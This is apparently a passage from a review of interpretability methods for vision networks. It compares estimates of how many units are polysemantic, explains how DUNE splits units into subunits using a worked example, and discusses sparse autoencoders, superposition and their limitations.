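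*PURE*'s figure of a few hundred out of 2,048 is far below the 85% that La Rosa and colleagues found, but *PURE* examined only the top 100 images, while La Rosa and colleagues covered the whole range of activations. Their remaining 15% are channels whose preference holds from weak activations to strong ones. The two figures therefore measure different things, and neither is a definitive count of polysemantic units.

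*NeurFlow* (2025) groups units as well as images, because one unit may represent several features and several units may share one. It divides each unit's images into semantic groups, then puts units with matching groups together. This assumes that the network cannot reliably detect a concept from a single unit.

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, turn the clusters into actual parts of the network. They group a unit's strongest activations by which inputs from the previous layer caused them, and then divide the unit's weights among new subunits. Suppose a unit has weights (2, 1, 3). A dog patch gives the inputs (4, 1, 0), so the inputs contribute 8, 1 and 0. A wheel patch gives (0, 1, 3), with contributions of 0, 1 and 9. The first weight goes to a dog subunit, the third to a wheel subunit, and each gets half of the second:

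| Patch | Dog subunit, weights (2, 0.5, 0) | Wheel subunit, weights (0, 0.5, 3) | Original unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 8.5 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Wheel | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10 |

The subunits always add up to the original value before the ReLU, so the network's output does not change. Bağcı and colleagues report that, in several models, their subunits are at least as coherent as those of the best existing methods. Any division of the weights, even a random one, would give the same exact sum, so the sum is not evidence of coherence. The clusters come from the strongest activations, so a meaning that appears only at weaker activations gets no subunit.

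### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder gives up single channels altogether and learns new directions in the space of a layer's activations, usually many more than there are channels. It turns the activations $a$ at one position into features $h$ and then tries to rebuild $a$ from them:

$$
h=\max(0,\,Ea+e),\qquad \hat a=Dh+d,\qquad
\text{minimise}\quad \lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j h_j .
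$$

The matrices $E$ and $D$ and the constants $e$ and $d$ come from training. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps most features at zero for each image.

The idea behind this is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has channels. Suppose two channels have activations $(a_1, a_2)$ of (1, 0) for a dog, (0, 1) for a wheel and (1, 1) for a clock. Both channels are polysemantic, but three features computed from them separate the objects: $\max(0,a_1-a_2)$ for dogs, $\max(0,a_2-a_1)$ for wheels and $\max(0,a_1+a_2-1)$ for clocks. This works only if dogs and wheels rarely appear at the same position, because together they give (1, 1), the same as a clock.

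Researchers still interpret each learned feature by looking at the images that activate it most, so its label needs the same tests as a channel's. The rebuilt activations $\hat a$ also differ slightly from the real ones, so a network that runs on them can produce different outputs. Training a standard autoencoder twice can also produce different features, although Bağcı and colleagues list a 2025 variant, the archetypal autoencoder, as stable.

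It is also uncertain how much clearer autoencoder features are than the original units. Bağcı and colleagues find that autoencoders with more coherent features tend to reproduce the network less faithfully. In an exploratory test with their machine score, Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic difference between the original units of a vision model and the features of two kinds of autoencoder. The studies used different measures and models. Ordinary units also already average between 0.80 and 0.91 on the machine score, which leaves little room for improvement. The score uses only extreme images, so it would not reflect any gain in the middle of the range, where the labels of single channels are weakest.
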